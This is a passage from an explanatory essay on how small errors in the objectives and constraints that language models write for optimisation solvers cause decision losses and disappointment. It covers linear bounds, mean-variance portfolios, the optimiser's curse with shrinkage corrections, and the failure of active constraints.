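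When an objective lies on the boundary between two cones, two or more plans tie for best. If cakes and bread both earn £10 an hour, every division of the 100 hours is optimal, and the solver's choice depends on its method. Some methods always return a corner, while others may return a mixture. *Spontaneous Reaction Silencing in Metabolic Optimization* (2009) proves that, for almost all objectives with a finite optimum, the best plan is unique. Ties occur only when the objective is perpendicular to an edge or face of the feasible set. That result allows coefficients to be any decimal, but language models often write round numbers, such as scores from 1 to 5 or a weight of 1 for each goal, which make ties much more likely. When plans tie, even a tiny change in a coefficient can determine which one the solver returns.

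### Objectives with falling returns

Plans can move gradually when the objective is *strictly concave*, which means that a plan halfway between two others is always worth more than their average. Suppose each additional hour of bread or cakes earns a little less than the one before, because the baker has to lower prices to sell more. Let *b* hours of bread earn 10*b* − *kb*², and let *c* hours of cakes earn *vc* − *kc*², where *v* is the extracted value and *k* sets how quickly returns fall. If the plan includes both products, the last hour of each must earn the same, since otherwise the baker could gain by moving time from one to the other. With 100 hours in total, this gives

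*b* = 50 + (10 − *v*) / 4*k*,

up to the limits of 0 and 100. The table shows the hours of bread in the solver's plan.

| Extracted value of a cake hour | Constant returns (*k* = 0) | Slowly falling returns (*k* = 0.001) | Quickly falling returns (*k* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £9.80 | 100 | 100 | 51 |
| £9.90 | 100 | 75 | 50.5 |
| £9.99 | 100 | 52.5 | 50.05 |
| £10.01 | 0 | 47.5 | 49.95 |
| £10.10 | 0 | 25 | 49.5 |
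| £10.20 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

With quickly falling returns, the 40p error moves only two hours. With slowly falling returns, it still moves all 100 hours, but each penny moves only 2.5. If *v* falls below £9.80 in the middle column, bread has reached its limit and further falls don't change the plan. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) reports a similar effect in simulations that added a quadratic term to linear problems, where small changes in the estimated values could still leave the plan unchanged.

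The best plan cannot jump here because no other plan is equally good. If two plans tied for best, the plan halfway between them would be better than both. Berge's maximum theorem, which Istace and colleagues use in their proof, then implies that the best plan moves continuously with the objective, as long as the feasible set is bounded, includes its boundary and contains every point on the straight line between any two of its plans. Whole-number problems fail the last condition because the plan halfway between two whole-number plans may contain fractions. The theorem also covers changes in the constraints, but only if the feasible set changes continuously. Errors in constraint coefficients can break that condition and cause a different kind of jump.

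A jump in the solution doesn't necessarily mean the user has lost anything, since the old and new plans may be worth the same. If each hour of baking bread truly earns £10 and each hour of baking cakes £9.80, with constant returns, moving all 100 hours from bread to cakes costs the baker 2% of the week's profit.

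## How much value does a small objective error cost?

The baker with 100 oven hours lost £20 when the solver moved every hour from bread to cakes. The loss could not have been much larger, because the solver picks a plan only if it scores at least as well on the extracted objective as the true best plan does. A small error is unlikely to make a much worse plan score that well.

### A limit for linear objectives

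Let *p* be the list of true coefficients and *q* the extracted list. The true objective for a plan *x* is *f*(*x*) = *p*·*x*, which multiplies each coefficient by the matching quantity in *x* and adds the results. The extracted objective is *g*(*x*) = *q*·*x*. As before, *x*\* is the best plan under *f*, and *y* is the plan the solver returns.

1. The decision loss is *p*·*x*\* − *p*·*y*, which equals *p*·(*x*\* − *y*).
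2. Because *y* is the best plan under *q*, it scores at least as well there as *x*\* does. So *q*·(*y* − *x*\*) is zero or positive.
3. Adding this amount to the loss cannot make it smaller, so

loss ≤ *p*·(*x*\* − *y*) + *q*·(*y* − *x*\*) = (*q* − *p*)·(*y* − *x*\*).

The loss is therefore at most the error in each coefficient times the change in the matching quantity, summed over all quantities. In the bakery, the bread coefficient is right and the cake coefficient is 40p too high. The plan has 100 more hours of cakes than it should, so the limit is £40. The actual loss is £20.

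The other £20 is the amount added in step 3, which is cakes' apparent advantage under the extracted objective (£1,020 against £1,000). The limit always equals the loss plus this apparent advantage. It is therefore close to the loss when the error is barely large enough to change the plan, and well above the loss when the error is much larger than that.

| Extracted value of a cake hour | Error | Limit on the loss | Actual loss |
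|---|---|---|---|
| £9.99 | £0.19 | £0 | £0 |
| £10.01 | £0.21 | £21 | £20 |
| £10.20 | £0.40 | £40 | £20 |
| £15.00 | £5.20 | £520 | £20 |

The first row has a limit of zero because the plan doesn't change. Zhang, Amin and Perakis note in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) that the loss is zero whenever the true and extracted coefficients lie in the same cone.

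The user doesn't know how far the plan will move until the problem is solved. A cautious user can assume it moves the greatest distance between any two feasible plans, but the resulting limit may be far too pessimistic. Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Covariance*, tested a related bound using shortest-path problems on grids. The bound limits how much a planner would gain from learning the actual costs before choosing a path, and is calculated by multiplying the size of the feasible set by the spread of the uncertain costs. It was about four times the true figure on a 5 × 5 grid and eight times on a 30 × 30 grid.

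### Twice the error, for any objective

A similar argument works for objectives of any shape and for whole-number plans. Let *h*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*) be the error in the value of plan *x*. Then

*f*(*x*\*) − *f*(*y*) = *h*(*y*) − *h*(*x*\*) − [*g*(*y*) − *g*(*x*\*)] ≤ *h*(*y*) − *h*(*x*\*),

because the solver's plan scores at least as well as *x*\* on the extracted objective. If the extracted value of every feasible plan is within ε of its true value, the solver can overrate its own plan by at most ε and underrate the best plan by at most ε. The loss is then at most 2ε. An inexact solver adds its own shortfall to this limit, as *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) shows in a short lemma.

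No limit smaller than 2ε holds in general. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives an example in which one action is truly worth 1 and the other 1 − 2ε, while the wrong objective assigns both a value of 1 − ε. Each value is off by only ε, but the two actions tie, so an optimiser may choose the worse one and lose 2ε.

The formula includes only the errors at the best plan and the chosen plan. Errors at other plans still matter, because a large enough overestimate can make any feasible plan the chosen one. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) notes that the loss can then be arbitrarily large. If an extracted objective is accurate for sensible plans but badly wrong for one strange plan, the solver can end up choosing the strange plan.

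An error that is the same for every plan causes no loss, because it cancels in *h*(*y*) − *h*(*x*\*). Subtracting a constant from the extracted objective can therefore tighten the limit. In the bakery with 100 oven hours, the extracted objective overstates the value of a plan by between £0 (all bread) and £40 (all cakes), so ε is £40 and the limit is £80. Subtracting £20 from every extracted value doesn't change the solver's choice, but every error is now at most £20 in either direction, so the limit falls to £40. Dividing every extracted value by a positive number doesn't change the choice either. If both profits are 25% too high, dividing by 1.25 removes the error and the limit falls to zero.

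Disappointment depends only on *h*(*y*), one of the two errors. The baker with 100 oven hours expects £1,020 and earns £980, a disappointment of £40 and a decision loss of £20.

### The average over many requests

A pipeline that handles many requests will make the same kind of mistake whether or not it matters to the problem. Suppose an hour spent on cakes truly earns between £9 and £11, spread evenly across bakeries, an hour spent on bread always earns £10, and the language model always overstates the value of cakes by 40p an hour. Only the bakeries where cakes truly earn between £9.60 and £10 get the wrong plan. These are a fifth of the total and lose £20 on average, so the average loss over all bakeries is £4. If the error is 20p instead, a tenth of the bakeries get the wrong plan and lose £10 on average, so halving the error cuts the average loss over all bakeries to a quarter, or £1.

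Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove that the average loss in linear programs grows with the square of the error when errors are small and the true coefficients are smoothly spread. In their simulations on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, the measured exponent was between 1.98 and 2.02. The result also holds for integer programs. This average is reassuring for someone who runs the pipeline on many problems, but less so for a single baker, whose one problem may be close to a boundary where the best solution changes. The average loss is also higher when the best options are often nearly tied, for example when rival suppliers quote similar prices.

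Some errors matter much more than others. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues also studied a battery that buys and sells electricity over 24 hours, with prices simulated from a limited number of scenarios. When they allocated more of those scenarios to the prices whose errors could change the plan, mostly off-peak prices, the average loss was 31% lower than when they divided the scenarios evenly.

### How a small coefficient error becomes a large value error

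The 2ε limit means the choice of plan can at most double an error in value. Any greater amplification must happen earlier, when errors in coefficients become errors in value. There, the solver multiplies coefficients by quantities that may be large, and often subtracts one large total from another.

Suppose a trader can buy up to *U* units of a product at £10.10 each and sell them for £10.00 each. The best plan is to buy none. The language model extracts a selling price of £10.20, which is 2% too high. A loss of 10p a unit now looks like a profit of 10p, so the solver's plan is to buy all *U* units.

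| Cap (*U*) | Predicted profit | True profit | Decision loss | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £1 | −£1 | £1 | £2 |
| 1,000 | £100 | −£100 | £100 | £200 |
| 100,000 | £10,000 | −£10,000 | £10,000 | £20,000 |

The price error is the same in every row, but the loss grows in proportion to the cap. The linear bound limits the loss to 20p times *U*, which is twice the actual loss. Omitting a cost can lead to the same purchases and the same loss, as when the product really sells for £10.20 but the formulation leaves out a 20p delivery charge on each sale.

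The error is 2% of the price but 200% of the true margin, and the margin determines the plan. The bakery's plan did not depend on a difference between price and cost. Every plan that used all 100 hours was worth about £1,000, so a 4% error in one coefficient could cost only a few per cent of the total. The trader's best plan is worth nothing, so the loss cannot be expressed as a percentage of its value. In the last row, the loss is only 1% of the £1 million in sales, but it comes entirely out of profit. The percentage error in a coefficient can therefore be a very misleading guide to the loss.

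Without a cap, the solver would report that the problem is unbounded, and somebody would probably look for a mistake. The cap limits the loss, but it also means the solver returns a solution with no warning of the mistake.

### Two assets that almost cancel

Some formulations limit the plan with a penalty in the objective instead of a cap. A standard example is mean-variance optimisation, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952 for choosing investments. It maximises expected return minus a penalty for variance, a measure of how widely returns fluctuate.

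Take two assets, each with a variance of 1, whose returns have a correlation of 0.99, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Each truly earns 0.10 more than cash. The investor puts fractions *a* and *b* of their wealth into the assets and the rest into cash. A fraction can be negative, which means that the investor borrows the asset and sells it (a *short sale*). The objective is expected return minus half the variance:

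0.10*a* + 0.10*b* − ½(*a*² + *b*² + 1.98*ab*).

Now suppose the language model extracts returns of 0.11 and 0.09 instead.

| | With the true returns | With the extracted returns |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings (*a*, *b*) | 0.05, 0.05 | 1.05, −0.95 |
| Predicted value | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| True value | 0.005 | −0.005 |

An error of one percentage point in each return moves each holding by 100% of the investor's wealth. The decision loss is 0.010, twice the value of the best plan, so the investor would have done better to keep everything in cash. The disappointment is 0.020.

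The cause is a trade that looks almost free of risk. Suppose the investor adds *t* to the first holding and subtracts *t* from the second. Because the assets move together, the gains and losses nearly cancel, so the trade's variance is only 0.02*t*². Its true expected return is zero, but the extracted returns make it appear to be 0.02*t*. The solver therefore maximises 0.02*t* − 0.01*t*², which gives *t* = 1. After the risk penalty, the trade appears to gain 0.01 but actually loses 0.01, because it adds risk without adding any expected return.

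The variances and covariances form a *covariance matrix*. This matrix has independent directions, called eigenvectors, each a mixture of assets in fixed proportions. The eigenvalue λ of a direction is the variance of its mixture when the holdings are scaled so that their squares add up to one. Here, the equal mixture has an eigenvalue of 1.99, and the mixture formed by buying one asset and selling the same amount of the other has an eigenvalue of 0.01.

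Let *e* be the part of the error in the returns that lies along one of these directions. The part of the objective that depends on the holding *z* in that direction is the expected return times *z*, minus λ*z*²/2. The error therefore moves the best holding by *e*/λ. Moving a distance *d* away from the true optimum costs λ*d*²/2, so the loss is

λ(*e*/λ)²/2 = *e*²/2λ.

When an eigenvalue is small, each unit of movement along its eigenvector loses little value, but the solver also moves much further, and the second effect is stronger. The inverse of the smallest eigenvalue therefore determines the largest loss that an error of a given size can cause. If both returns were 0.01 too high, the error would lie along the equal mixture and the loss would be only 0.00005, about 1/200 of the loss in the example.

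The next table keeps the extracted returns at 0.11 and 0.09 and changes only the correlation.

| Correlation | Smallest eigenvalue | Change in each holding | Value of the best plan | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0053 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0050 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0050 | 0.1 |

The same reasoning applies outside finance if λ is the curvature of the objective, meaning how quickly returns fall. *Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) gives an example in which an error of ε in the slope moves the best point by exactly ε/λ. In the bakery with falling returns, the error of 40p an hour cost the baker 40p in total when returns fell quickly and £20 when they fell slowly.

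Errors in the covariance matrix can have a similar effect. Fonseca (2026), in *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio*, considers an investor who ignores expected returns and wants the lowest variance. The decision loss equals the variance of the difference between the chosen portfolio and the best one. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant doesn't change the portfolio, so it adds no loss. But the solution depends on the inverse of the matrix, and *Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios* (2026) identifies this inverse as the source of instability when some mixture of assets has almost no variance.

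Constraints can prevent most of the loss. If the investor cannot sell short, the same wrong returns lead the solver to more than double the holding of the first asset, to 0.11, and cut the second to 0. The true value falls by only 1.5%, from 0.00503 to 0.00495.

### The dispute over "error maximisation"

Investment researchers have argued for decades about whether such errors make optimised portfolios useless. They largely agree that the chosen portfolio is sensitive to these errors, but disagree about how much value is lost as a result.

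Best and Grauer (1991), in *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, found that when holdings could not be negative, a surprisingly small increase in the expected return of a single asset drove half the securities out of the portfolio but hardly changed the portfolio's expected return and standard deviation. When the only constraint was the budget, the portfolio's expected return and variance could be extremely sensitive, as well as its holdings. In the two-asset example, too, the loss is small when short sales are banned and large when they are allowed. *Extreme mean-variance solutions* (2009) argues that extreme portfolios result more from leaving out realistic constraints than from estimation errors.

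The best-known criticism of mean-variance optimisation is Michaud's. *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (1989) argues that the method's major problem is its tendency to maximise the effects of errors in its inputs, and that unconstrained optimisation can do worse than dividing the money equally. Michaud still considered the method better than many ad hoc techniques and thought that sensible constraints and adjusted inputs could improve it. His later book, *Efficient Asset Management* (1998), describes the problem as "a molehill of garbage in, a mountain of garbage out". It claims both that small changes in the inputs often produce large changes in the portfolio and that optimised portfolios often have little reliable investment value.

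Mark Kritzman disagreed in *Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?* (2006), which, according to Michaud, called the charge of error maximisation hype. In an interview with Resolve's Gestalt University (2019), an investment podcast, Kritzman granted that a basic optimiser maximises errors in the portfolio's weights, but said that the portfolio's expected return and variance would hardly change. *Error Maximization*, a chapter of *A Practitioner's Guide to Asset Allocation*, which Kritzman wrote with colleagues, explains why. If assets have similar returns and risks, small errors can lead the optimiser to hold very wrong amounts of each, but the wrong amounts make little difference.

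This argument works when the solver can only exchange one holding for another, because that limits how much it can move. It fails in the two-asset example, where the assets are almost identical but the solver can borrow one to buy the other. Their similarity makes them interchangeable, but it also makes the trade look safe, so the solver makes it very large.

In a comment on Kritzman's paper, Michaud (2019) tested the claim about value using Kritzman's own examples. One was a choice among eight countries' share indices with nearly identical expected returns. Michaud treated Kritzman's figures as true, simulated 60 months of returns from them, and measured how well portfolios based on this limited sample performed under Kritzman's figures. The table gives the results for three levels of risk aversion, with value measured as annual utility.

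| Risk aversion | Best portfolio | Average optimised portfolio | Average decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −2.0 | 2.9 |

These losses are substantial, and equal weights did better at all three levels. In the other example, with four very different indices, the optimised portfolio also lost substantial value and did about as well as equal weights.

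Michaud's test shows that the loss can be large even for similar assets, but the estimation errors in it were not small. If an index's annual returns have a standard deviation of 18%, a five-year average typically misses the true mean by about eight percentage points, far more than the differences between countries with nearly identical expected returns. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) had already blamed the poor record of optimised portfolios on short samples, which often produce implausible expectations. It found that optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights when the inputs were simple but based on longer samples.

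Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the errors. Under the formula *e*²/2λ, an error four times as large causes sixteen times the loss, unless a constraint stops the solver first. Kritzman's argument holds for small errors and limited trades, while Michaud's results show what happens when investors estimate returns from five years of data. The loss from a language model's extraction errors likewise depends on how large the errors are compared with the differences between the options, and on how far the constraints let the plan move.

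Changes in the solution can also have a cost that the objective leaves out. Palczewski and Palczewski (2014), in *Theoretical and empirical estimates of mean-variance portfolio sensitivity*, point out that errors in the weights cause unnecessarily large and frequent trades. An investor who rebuilds the portfolio monthly pays for those trades each time, even if all the portfolios are worth the same.

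## Why does an optimiser favour options whose value is overestimated?

An error in the extracted objective raises the apparent value of some plans and lowers that of others. The solver picks the plan with the highest apparent value, so it is more likely to pick one whose value the error has raised. The chosen plan's apparent value therefore tends to be too high, even if the apparent values of all the plans are right on average.

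The baker has 100 oven hours. An hour of bread actually earns £10, and an hour of cakes £9.80. Suppose the language model always gets the bread figure right but is equally likely to write £9.40 or £10.20 for cakes each time it reads the request, so its figure for cakes is right on average.

| Extracted value of a cake hour | Plan | Predicted profit | True profit | Decision loss | Disappointment |
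|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £9.40 | All bread | £1,000 | £1,000 | £0 | £0 |
| £10.20 | All cakes | £1,020 | £980 | £20 | £40 |
| Average | | £1,010 | £990 | £10 | £20 |

When the figure for cakes is too high, the solver assigns every hour to cakes, and the error raises the predicted profit. An underestimate of the same size doesn't affect the prediction, because the solver leaves cakes out.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each of a client's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They define an option's true value as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real study can only estimate this value, and the estimate is *unbiased* if its errors would average zero over many repetitions. Smith and Winkler proved that people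 who always choose the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than estimated, on average, even when every estimate is unbiased.

### The proof

Let μ₁, …, μₙ be the true values of *n* options, and V₁, …, Vₙ their estimates. Let *k* be the option with the highest estimate, and let E[ ] be the average over the estimation errors. The estimates are unbiased if E[Vᵢ] = μᵢ for every option *i*.

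The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which concerns *convex* functions. A function is convex if its value at the midpoint between two inputs is never more than the average of its values at those inputs. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average input. Taking the maximum of a list is convex, because two lists may have their highest entries in different places, and averaging the lists first dilutes both. Therefore

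E[V*ₖ*] = E[max Vᵢ] ≥ max E[Vᵢ] = max μᵢ ≥ E[μ*ₖ*].

The last step holds because no option is worth more than the best one. So the average estimated value of the chosen option is at least the true value of the best option, which is at least the average true value of the chosen option. For the baker, these figures are £1,010, £1,000 and £990.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, use the same argument for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the one with the best results. They also split the disappointment into two parts:

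disappointment = (promise − true optimum) + decision loss.

The baker's average disappointment of £20 has two parts. On average, the forecast for the chosen option is £10 above the true value of the best option, and the chosen option is worth £10 less than the best one, which is the decision loss. A better forecast can reduce the disappointment without reducing the decision loss, because that loss depends only on which option the baker chooses.

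A simpler proof compares the chosen option, *k*, with the option that has the highest true value, *m*. Option *k* has an estimate at least as high as *m*'s and a true value no higher than *m*'s, so the disappointment, V*ₖ* − μ*ₖ*, is at least V*ₘ* − μ*ₘ*, which averages zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the average disappointment is zero only if the estimates are certain to pick the best option.

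The result also covers problems with infinitely many plans. If the extracted coefficients of a linear objective are right on average, so is the estimated value of every plan, and the maximum over the feasible set is still convex in the coefficients. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, apply Jensen's inequality to planners who optimise over a general feasible set using a limited sample. They also derive an approximation of the bias that the planner can subtract.

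### How large the disappointment is

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options each have a true value of zero. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. Since the true value is zero, the expected disappointment is also about 0.85, and it grows as the number of options increases.

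The expected overestimate is proportional to the standard error of the estimates. Suppose the baker can rent one of three market stalls, each of which would earn £500 a week, and the language model estimates their earnings with a standard error of £40. The highest of the three estimates will be £534 on average. If the baker rents that stall, its earnings will fall short of the forecast by an average of £34 a week, but there is no decision loss because the other stalls would earn the same.

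Errors do less harm when the options share them. Suppose two stalls are each worth £100 a day, each estimate is equally likely to be £10 too high or £10 too low, and the optimiser picks the stall with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate averages £105. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the average is £100, so there is no disappointment on average. If they are always wrong in opposite directions, the higher estimate is always £110. Smith and Winkler expected errors to be positively correlated in practice, because estimates often share inputs. For example, every plan for developing an oil field depends on the same guess about how much oil the field holds.

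The disappointment also shrinks when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with a standard error of 1. At Δ = 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the chance of picking the best option is 73%. Because of an error in the simulation, the disappointments in Figure 3 of their 2006 article are wrong (it shows 0.22 for this case), though the chances of picking the best option are correct. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction, but Ben-Haim's lecture notes still reproduce the original figure.

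The published disappointment figures appear to leave out the decision loss, because they match the average estimated value of the chosen option minus the true value of the best option. At Δ = 1, the chosen option's estimated value averages about 1.22 and its true value about 0.68, while the best option is worth 1. The table gives the corrected figures, with the decision loss found by subtraction.

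| Separation (Δ) | Chance of choosing the best option | Promise minus true optimum (printed in 2006 as the disappointment) | Decision loss | Correct disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All options tie | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 66% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

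The disappointment falls steadily as the options move apart in value, but the decision loss rises before it falls. Wrong choices are common when the options are nearly equal, but they lose little value. As the gaps widen, wrong choices lose more value but become rarer. The average loss is highest when the gap between neighbouring options is a little smaller than the standard error.

### Correcting the promise

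Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with a *prior*, a description of how the true values of such options usually vary. Bayes' rule combines the two into a revised estimate called the posterior mean, and the decision-maker chooses the option with the highest posterior mean. If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the revised estimate is

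prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean),

where *w* is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. This is called *shrinkage* because it pulls the estimates towards the prior mean.

Suppose stalls in the baker's town earn £500 a week on average, with a standard deviation of £40, and the estimates also have a standard error of £40. Then *w* is 1,600 / (1,600 + 1,600) = 0.5. If the language model estimates that a stall will earn £560, the baker should expect £530.

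This removes the average disappointment because £530 is the average true value of stalls in this position, given all the estimates. Picking the stall with the highest revised estimate uses only those estimates, so it adds no information about the stall's true value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that choosing by posterior means gives an average true value at least as high as choosing by the raw estimates does.

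If all the estimates have the same error variance and the same prior, shrinkage corrects the estimated value of the chosen option but doesn't change which option is chosen. Each estimate moves the same fraction of the way towards the same mean, so the highest one stays highest. The baker still picks the same stall, so the decision loss doesn't change.

Differences in error variance between options can change which one the optimiser chooses. The variances may differ if, for example, the language model guesses one stall's earnings from a vague description and calculates another's from last year's accounts.

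| Stall | Raw estimate | Standard error | *w* | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague description | £560 | £40 | 0.5 | £530 |
| Last year's accounts | £550 | £20 | 0.8 | £540 |

The raw estimates favour the stall with the vague description, but the revised ones favour the stall with accounts. A reader's comment on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a similar example with boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. Nine others hold 45 each, but their labels contain large random errors, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who trusts the labels picks that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

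Extracted objectives often mix measured and guessed numbers, as in the trip planner described earlier. A solver given only the raw numbers cannot make this adjustment.

### Where the prior comes from

The revised estimates avoid disappointment on average only if the prior is right. Suppose the baker thinks that the stalls' true earnings have a standard deviation of £80, when it is really £40. Then *w* is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the estimate of £560 shrinks only to £548, which is £18 too high on average. If the baker assumes £20, *w* is 0.2 and the revised estimate is £512, which is £18 too low. With a very wide prior, *w* is close to 1, and nearly all of the original disappointment remains. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that priors are usually wrong in this direction, because people who know little about the options tend to choose priors that are too wide.

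Ben-Haim objects that the remedy requires probability distributions that the decision-maker may be unable to obtain. *The best cause will disappoint you*, which introduces the curse to people who compare charities, quotes the view that rough estimates need such an adjustment but that a formal calculation can rarely supply it.

Smith and Winkler suggest learning part of the prior from the estimates, so that each estimate shrinks towards a mixture of an assumed mean and the average of all the estimates. Mudd et al. (2025), who study companies that run many online experiments, let the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments so that the results depend less on the choice of prior.

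The baker could correct the overestimate without a prior by choosing a stall using one set of estimates and forecasting its earnings from a separate set. If the second set is unbiased and its errors are independent of those in the first, the forecast for the chosen stall is right on average. However, the choice then uses only part of the available information. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, no correction was best for every purpose, and they recommend choosing by the uncorrected averages when the aim is to keep the decision loss low.

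### Random misreadings and habitual omissions

The theorem requires errors that average zero for each option, and some of a language model's errors may come close to this. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different formulations. If a model sometimes reads a blurred figure too high and sometimes too low, its repeated readings resemble Smith and Winkler's noisy estimates.

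Random errors can be biased. If a language model is equally likely to move a decimal point one place left or right, it turns a true value of £10 into £1 or £100, which average £50.50. The optimiser's curse then adds to this upward bias.

Other errors may be the same on every reading. Suppose cakes bring in £10.20 an hour before the cost of boxes, which is 40p an hour. If the language model always leaves out the boxes, it writes £10.20. A single run with this error gives the same plan and the same £40 disappointment as an unlucky random reading. Averaging the figures from several runs reduces random errors but leaves this one at 40p.

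| Readings averaged | Chance of the wrong plan if the model writes £9.40 or £10.20 at random | Chance of the wrong plan if it always leaves out the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 19% | 100% |
| 25 | Less than 1% | 100% |

Averaging the 25 readings reduces random errors because they tend to cancel, but it does not remove a *systematic bias* such as a habitual omission, which all 25 readings share. Shrinkage does not remove it either, unless somebody knows about the habit and adjusts for it.

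A systematic bias can also reduce or reverse the disappointment. In the original bakery, undervaluing bread cost the baker money every day without causing any disappointment. So the theorem's conclusion about average disappointment does not apply to biased estimates. Still, the solver picks a worse plan only if the error favours that plan over the best one.

The counts by error type don't show how many extraction errors are random and how many are habitual. The *OptArgus* panel, for example, contains only one output per model for each problem, so it cannot show whether a model would repeat a mistake on the same request. There is some evidence of habits. In *NLData2Opt*, some models copied an old value instead of forecasting a new one. When prices rise steadily, that method underestimates them every time.

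### Why an accurate model can still promise too much

Researchers who use data to improve decisions face the same problem. They fit a statistical model to past records, use it to find a better policy, and then often use the model's predictions to estimate how much better the policy is. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) looked for this practice in ten years of *Management Science* articles. They used GPT-5.2 to screen 875 titles and abstracts, then read the 111 articles that looked relevant. Of the 55 that met their criteria, 53 used a model's predictions to evaluate the policy, and 35 of those used exactly the same model to choose it. The sample covers only one journal and favours papers that advertise an improvement, so it doesn't measure how common the practice is elsewhere.

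Twenty-five of the 53 papers defended their results by citing the model's accuracy, but Bastani and colleagues show that an accurate model can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, and then falls to zero at the maximum. Researchers test evenly spaced doses across the whole range and fit a straight line through zero. The line fits very well, with a typical error of about 6. But because the line keeps rising, an optimiser picks the maximum dose, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the true benefit is zero. The disappointment depends only on the error at the chosen dose, which an average over all the tested doses can hide.

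Some papers used *sample splitting*, in which researchers fit one model to part of the data to choose the policy and another to the rest to evaluate it. Like the baker's second set of estimates, this corrects for random noise. It fails in the dose example because both parts of the data give almost the same straight line, so the second line overestimates the value of the chosen dose about as much as the first.

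A more flexible model may not solve the problem. Such models need *regularisation*, which shrinks estimated effects that the data cannot determine well, and this can introduce another bias. Bastani and colleagues give an example with two towns, one of which received almost all past refugees. A personal trait, such as education, helps refugees equally in both towns, but the records contain too few people in the other town to show this. A common form of regularisation treats half of the trait's effect as general and half as specific to the usual town. The model then predicts that refugees with low scores on this trait would do better in the other town, although moving them would change nothing. The predictions for the usual town remain accurate, and a model estimated from fresh data makes the same mistake.

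They then simulated the placement of refugees in 43 American locations, with employment chances designed so that no feasible assignment could do better than a random one. Following a published method, they estimated a model, optimised the assignment and used the model's predictions to evaluate it. They found an apparent employment gain of around 60%, all of it false. Two earlier studies had used such evaluations to report gains of 22% to 75% from real data. The simulation doesn't prove that those gains were false too, and one of the teams has since produced estimates that don't rely on a model's predictions.

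The study covers statistical models, not language models that write formulations, but its formula for the bias applies to both. The expected disappointment is the average error in the estimated value of the chosen plan, and a second estimate corrects it only if that estimate doesn't have the same error. If the baker checks the all-cakes plan by asking the same language model for a new formulation, and the model leaves out the boxes again, the predicted profit will again be £1,020.

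## Why do small errors in constraints make optimal plans fail?

The baker who gave all 100 oven hours to cakes earned less than expected but could still bake them, because an error in the objective doesn't change which plans are feasible. An error in a constraint can make an infeasible plan look feasible. Optimal plans are especially vulnerable to such errors because they usually leave no slack in the constraints that matter most.

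In the original bakery, four batches of bread and six of cakes use all 16 staff hours. If a batch of cakes takes 2 hours and 3 minutes instead of 2 hours, the plan needs 16.3 hours and the baker can't finish it. A plan with four batches of bread and five of cakes would need only 14.25 hours, so the baker could still finish it despite the mistake.

An error in the other direction costs money but leaves the plan workable. If the language model writes 2.05 hours and the true figure is 2, the solver chooses about 4.3 batches of bread and 5.7 of cakes, and the baker earns £514 instead of £520.

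### Why an active constraint fails half the time

Suppose the true coefficients of a constraint are equally likely to lie above or below the written ones by any given amount. An active constraint has no slack to absorb an error, so the plan violates it about half the time. Smaller errors make the violation smaller but no less likely. If a plan has ten active constraints with independent errors, all ten hold only about once in a thousand cases.

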